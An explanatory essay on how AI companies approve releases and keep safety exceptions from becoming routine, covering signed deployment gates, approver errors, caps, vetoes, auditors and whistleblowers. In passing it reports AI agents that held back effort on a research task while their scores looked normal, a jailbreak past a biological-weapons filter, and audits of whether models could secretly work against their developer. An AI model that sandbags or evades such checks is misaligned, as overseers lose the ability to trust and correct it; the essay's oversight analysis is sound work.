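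Coverage, the number of conversations that the filters examined divided by the number that took place, is a better measure of a bypass than a count of the dangerous conversations they logged. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons filters on contractors' conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking, and The Next Web reports that it switched off the logging too. Anyone who checked the log for dangerous conversations on those platforms would therefore have found none, whereas a coverage check would have shown that the filters had examined none of the roughly 133 million conversations.

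Anthropic had a Claude model search the stored conversations for what it had missed. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic then raised its February assessment of the risk, which had overlooked these platforms, from very low to low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought.

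A company could track the share of its failures that the responsible monitor caught first. The monitor caught none of the three failures described here. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes a filter that was supposed to keep certain research transcripts out of training data but failed across several generations of models. Staff discovered this while investigating odd behaviour in a new model. The commentary also describes AI agents that held back effort on a research task while their automated scores looked normal. Staff found out three days later by reading the agents' shared notebook. In the third case, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had gained unauthorised access to some models, according to The Next Web.

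Anthropic has published one set of figures that resembles a bypass rate. During reinforcement learning, the system that scores a model's answers is generally not supposed to see the model's private reasoning, because the model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the scorer. In the affected training, reasoning leaked to the scorer at a rate of 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. The leaks broke a technical rule and didn't bypass an approval, but the figures show that a company can publish an error rate for one of its safety controls.

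Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose what to include. Mowshowitz welcomed the August report and thought it revealed much that Anthropic could have kept quiet, but his favourable view depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst. Anthropic had a Claude model compare a draft with internal records, and published the model's criticisms. The model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely. The review acknowledged the model's obvious conflict of interest, but if anything that conflict makes the criticisms more credible.

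Outsiders who try to count departures themselves run into disputes over definitions. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that Anthropic broke its policy by giving launch partners access to the model weeks before it published the required discussion of the risks. The requirement applied to publicly deployed models, and according to the post, Anthropic had not defined public release. Giving a model to selected partners isn't public release in the everyday sense, but the post argues that Anthropic treated a later release to 40 more organisations as public, and that there is no principled difference between the two releases. An auditor would record one violation or none, depending on the definition.

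Anthropic may eventually have the records to count bypasses properly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. The plan doesn't mention comparing deployments with approvals, but if the logs record both, Anthropic could calculate a bypass rate from them with little extra work.

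## What keeps exceptions from becoming the normal route?

Besides counting bypasses, a company can try to prevent them by making its systems reject unapproved changes, putting limits on exceptions, or giving the decision to people with less to gain from a launch. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies at an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software and from organisations where exceptions became routine.

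### A deployment system that checks the approvals

xAI required a review of changes to Grok's system prompt, but in May 2025 someone put an edit into the live service without one. This would be much harder if the servers loaded only signed versions. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed file.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes how such a gate could work for an AI model:

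1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, attack it to find weaknesses, and rehearse withdrawing it.
2. A program writes the results into a single record, called a manifest, along with a fingerprint of the exact model, prompt, tools and routing (the rules for which model answers which request).
3. A safety approver and a security approver, working independently, each sign the record.
4. Before the release goes live, the deployment system checks it against the record. If any check fails, the release stays offline.

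| What the record contains | What blocks the release |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model, prompt, tools and routing | The version about to go live is different |
| Estimated risk in six areas, such as cyberattacks and fraud, with a limit for each | Any estimate is above its limit |
| Confirmation that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are ready | Any one of them is missing |
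| Unresolved findings serious enough to block a release | There is at least one |
| Expiry date | It has passed |
| The approvers' signatures | One is missing or invalid |

A release has to pass every check, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. In OpenAI's decision on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, by contrast, favourable user tests could outweigh the expert testers' doubts. The fingerprint would also reveal whether a team kept training its model after the tests. Any material change cancels the approval, so the team needs a new evaluation and new signatures.

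Eslamimehr tested only part of this design, using PRISM, a program that explores every path through a model of a process, to check a simplified version with eight states and eleven transitions. In that version, no release could be live without meeting every requirement, and an expired or altered record always took the release out of use. Eslamimehr has not yet built the proposed signing and rollback services. Eslamimehr also sent 84 test cases to each of ten AI models, but this measured how the models answered harmful and harmless requests, so it is not evidence that the gate works.

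The gate protects only servers that check signatures. It would not have stopped Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India, because Microsoft was running its own copy. An administrator who can turn off the check can bypass the gate, so Eslamimehr wants different people to control the rules, the keys and the rollbacks. The design also does not cover attempts to deceive the approvers, so a signature is still valid if an executive talks a tired approver into giving it.

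### Two approvers can make the same mistake

Two-person authorisation prevents one employee from releasing a change alone, but it is weaker than it sounds if both people face the same deadline or read the same summary. Suppose two approvers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads them both, such as a badly configured test. The chance that both miss the fault is then:

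0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 6%

A third approver would lower this only to 5.1%, and no number of approvers could get it below 5%. Eslamimehr derived the formula for automated detectors, but the same reasoning applies to people.

Choosing a second approver who will notice different problems from the first helps a company more than adding a third signature. A teammate is probably good enough for a small wording change. For a change to the filters on biological weapons, the second approver should read the original test results and should not report to the person who wants the launch.

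### The case against heavy approval

More approvals can slow releases without making them safer. Staff may avoid the process, or save up changes for one large release that is harder to check. The best-known evidence for this is DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research programme on how organisations deliver software.

Almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, answered the survey that year. DORA grouped respondents by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures and what share of changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

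*Accelerate*, a book from the same research programme, likewise reports that outside approval did not correlate with the failure rate but was associated with slower delivery and recovery. It concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process.

The 2019 report also argues that extra approvals make failures more likely, because they lead to larger and less frequent releases. This is plausible but less certain. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after their releases go wrong, so failures may be a cause of heavy approval as well as a result of it, and a survey can't easily separate the two. The data also predates AI agents that write much of a company's code.

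DORA accepts that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and suggests that a teammate approve each change during code review, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures rather than from approval itself.

### Do these findings apply to rare disasters?

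DORA's findings apply only in part to AI releases. DORA counted a change as a failure if it degraded a service and needed a fix, such as a rollback. Light approval can work for a team that notices such failures quickly and can reverse them within the hour. But a rollback can't recover a stolen model or undo an attack that a model has already helped someone carry out.

The benefit of preventing disasters would also be hard to detect in a survey like DORA's. Suppose a thorough review cuts the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 releases to 1 in 2,000. Over 1,000 releases, it prevents half a disaster on average, while perhaps 100 releases fail in ordinary ways with or without it. The failure rate would barely change, even if the review were well worth having.

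The findings about people's behaviour probably apply better to AI teams. They don't like waiting either, and saving up changes is at least as risky for them, since training adjustments can interact. So it makes sense to reserve heavy review for the few changes that could cause severe or irreversible harm, and to rely on peer review and automated tests for the rest.

### More reviewers and the cost of delay

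Hiring reviewers shortens the queue, while requiring more approvals for each change lengthens it. In the earlier queueing example, a team could review ten changes a week, and a quarter of the 12 changes submitted each week went through the fast path. If the company hired enough people to review 13 a week, all 12 could get a full review, with an average wait of a week.

Hiring more reviewers keeps exceptions from becoming the normal route only if the new reviewers are competent and the company keeps hiring as it grows. A shorter queue doesn't show that reviews are careful, because reviewers who approve everything also shorten it.

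Even with enough reviewers, a careful review takes time. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow the pace of its releases. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of harm. Suppose a week's delay costs a company $20 million and the possible harm is $200 billion, which is within the range that OpenAI's framework calls severe. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than:

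$20 million / $200 billion = 1 in 10,000

But if the company would bear only $5 billion of the harm itself, the delay would serve its own interests only if it lowered the chance of harm by more than 1 in 250. That threshold is 40 times higher because the company ignores the harm to everyone else. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the calculation can't be used to decide whether to delay a particular launch. But it shows why someone other than the product's managers should make that decision.

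Delaying a better safeguard can itself increase risk, so urgent safeguard fixes need their own route.

### Expiry dates, caps and later reviews

NASA's neglected shuttle waivers show why exceptions need an expiry date. An exception also has to stop working on that date, because a date written in a file would not have been enough if nobody looked at it.

In Eslamimehr's design, an expired release goes out of use. That makes the expiry hard to ignore, but it may be too drastic. If a chatbot with millions of users were about to go offline at midnight, managers would probably renew its approval without reading it. Returning to an older approved version would cause less disruption, so staff would be less tempted to renew automatically.

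A cap limits how many exceptions a company can grant before a further step, such as a wider review, is triggered. Suppose a company averages three real emergencies a quarter, and the sixth exception in a quarter triggers the review. If emergencies occur independently, chance alone will trigger it in about 8% of quarters. If staff start using the exception twice as often, that share rises to about 55%. The cap would therefore probably reveal the change within a few quarters, with few false alarms.

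Nobody appears to have tested a cap like this on AI releases. It could block the response to a real emergency. US agencies' use of emergency rules surged during the pandemic, and a fixed limit would have stopped them when they most needed to act quickly. Reaching the cap should therefore halt optional launches or bring in more senior reviewers, but not stop urgent repairs. Staff may also avoid the cap by labelling emergency exceptions as something else.

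Mandatory review after each exception can find misuse and faults in the normal process. It works only if reviewers have time for every case and can reverse a change they disagree with. There is some evidence that acting on the findings matters. In DORA's survey, organisations that acted on what they learned from disaster-recovery exercises were 1.4 times more likely to be in the top-performing group. But good management could explain both the follow-up and the performance.

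### A veto outside the product line

These controls still leave someone with the power to go ahead with a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends that OpenAI remove that power and assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards. At Google DeepMind, the institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommends that the company have a clear decision-maker, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

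In spring 2026, before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told the institute that external safety tests of its latest flagship had finished only after broad internal deployment. It called internal deployment "a meaningful surface to consider" once models reached High cyber capability, and said it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could be deployed internally, which largely meets the recommendation. But it said only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a review at each stage does not by itself stop the chief executive from overruling the group.

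Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can add their own controls and whose weaknesses outsiders can study. Openness does help outsiders find faults, but once a company has published a model's weights, it can't roll back other people's copies or make them expire, so the review before release matters even more.

The institute's recommendations are expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether they prevent bad launches. Removing the override could also achieve less than supporters of the change hope if executives choose the group's members, because they can appoint people who rarely object. It would be safer to let the group's veto stand unless a body outside the business reversed it.

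OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has four members and can halt releases. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter, the chair, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never needed its veto or is reluctant to use it. Publishing the number of releases it has delayed would help, and would reveal few secrets.

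The overlap between OpenAI's two boards still limits the committee's independence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, two of the eleven directors sit only on the nonprofit's board. They are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment in September 2026 raised the number from one.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions. Early advice is probably more useful than a late objection. But a vice-president who also runs research has a stake in the models' success, which makes it more important that someone else holds a veto.

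### Outside auditors and staff who report problems

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules if the auditor can see the records and publish the result. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to place "embedded assessors" inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

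This is much deeper access than a few days with a finished model. It is still less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

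Apollo's assessment will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the safeguards would detect it. An audit of approvals would instead look for bypasses by comparing the list of live changes with the list of approvals, which takes less technical skill but requires complete access to both lists.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, want Congress to establish permanent outside checks. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They argue that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's hacking incidents if the AI companies had kept quiet. That claim is too strong for OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face detected the attack itself and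 announced it first. Anthropic's cases support their argument better, because nobody noticed them for months. But even a licensed auditor would have missed those cases if it had read only the company's policies and not its test records.

Employees may know about a skipped review long before an auditor arrives, but even a good whistleblowing policy does little if they don't trust it. The *AI Safety Index* found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy, and that even the best policies were weak on how to investigate a report.

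OpenAI's recent conduct may make staff more cautious. The company dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the researchers mishandled sensitive information. It did not reveal what they had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether they were exposing a safety problem. A company has good reasons to protect its model designs, but staff need to be able to report a bypass safely to at least one outside recipient.

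The embedded assessors could have been that recipient. However, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but they would have to know whom to ask for. This doesn't help an engineer who wants to report her own manager in confidence.

### A policy for an urgent safeguard fix

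The invented policy below combines several of these remedies for a company that needs to repair a safeguard quickly. It lets staff add protections, but not remove them, without the normal review.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A safeguard is failing, and waiting for the normal review would expose people to serious harm |
| Who may authorise it | The on-call engineer proposes the fix, and a duty safety officer from outside the product team approves it; both sign |
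| What it may change | Staff may add a blocking rule, switch off a feature or return to an approved version |
| What it may not change | Staff may not retrain the model, loosen a filter or add anything unrelated to the fault |
| Checks before release | Automated tests on harmful and harmless requests, then 30 minutes with 1% of users |
| Expiry | After 72 hours, the affected feature switches off unless reviewers have approved a permanent fix |
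| Review afterwards | Within five working days, by someone who took no part |
| Cap | The sixth use in a quarter triggers a wider review and halts optional launches, but not further repairs |

Suppose at nine on a Saturday evening, a user reports a way to get a chatbot past its filter on biological weapons. The on-call engineer writes a rule to block the trick and leaves every existing rule in place, so the filter can't become more permissive. In tests, the new rule stops 48 of 50 harmful requests but also blocks six of 200 harmless biology questions. The duty safety officer judges these results acceptable for three days and approves the rule, which is running for all users by half past ten.

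On Sunday, a product manager asks the engineer to include a small change that would make the chatbot refuse fewer chemistry questions. It may be a good change, but it loosens a filter, so the deployment system rejects the emergency signatures and the change has to wait for a full review.

The emergency approval expires at 10:30 on Tuesday evening. If reviewers have not approved a permanent fix by then, the chatbot stops answering detailed biology questions, because removing the rule would reopen the gap. The product team therefore has a good reason to get the review finished.

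The later reviewer checks whether the emergency was real, whether the live change matched the one that both people signed, and how many harmless questions the change blocked. She also finds out why the original tests missed the trick and adds it to those tests. She sends her report to both the safety committee and the product's managers, and she can order the team to withdraw the rule if a better one is ready.
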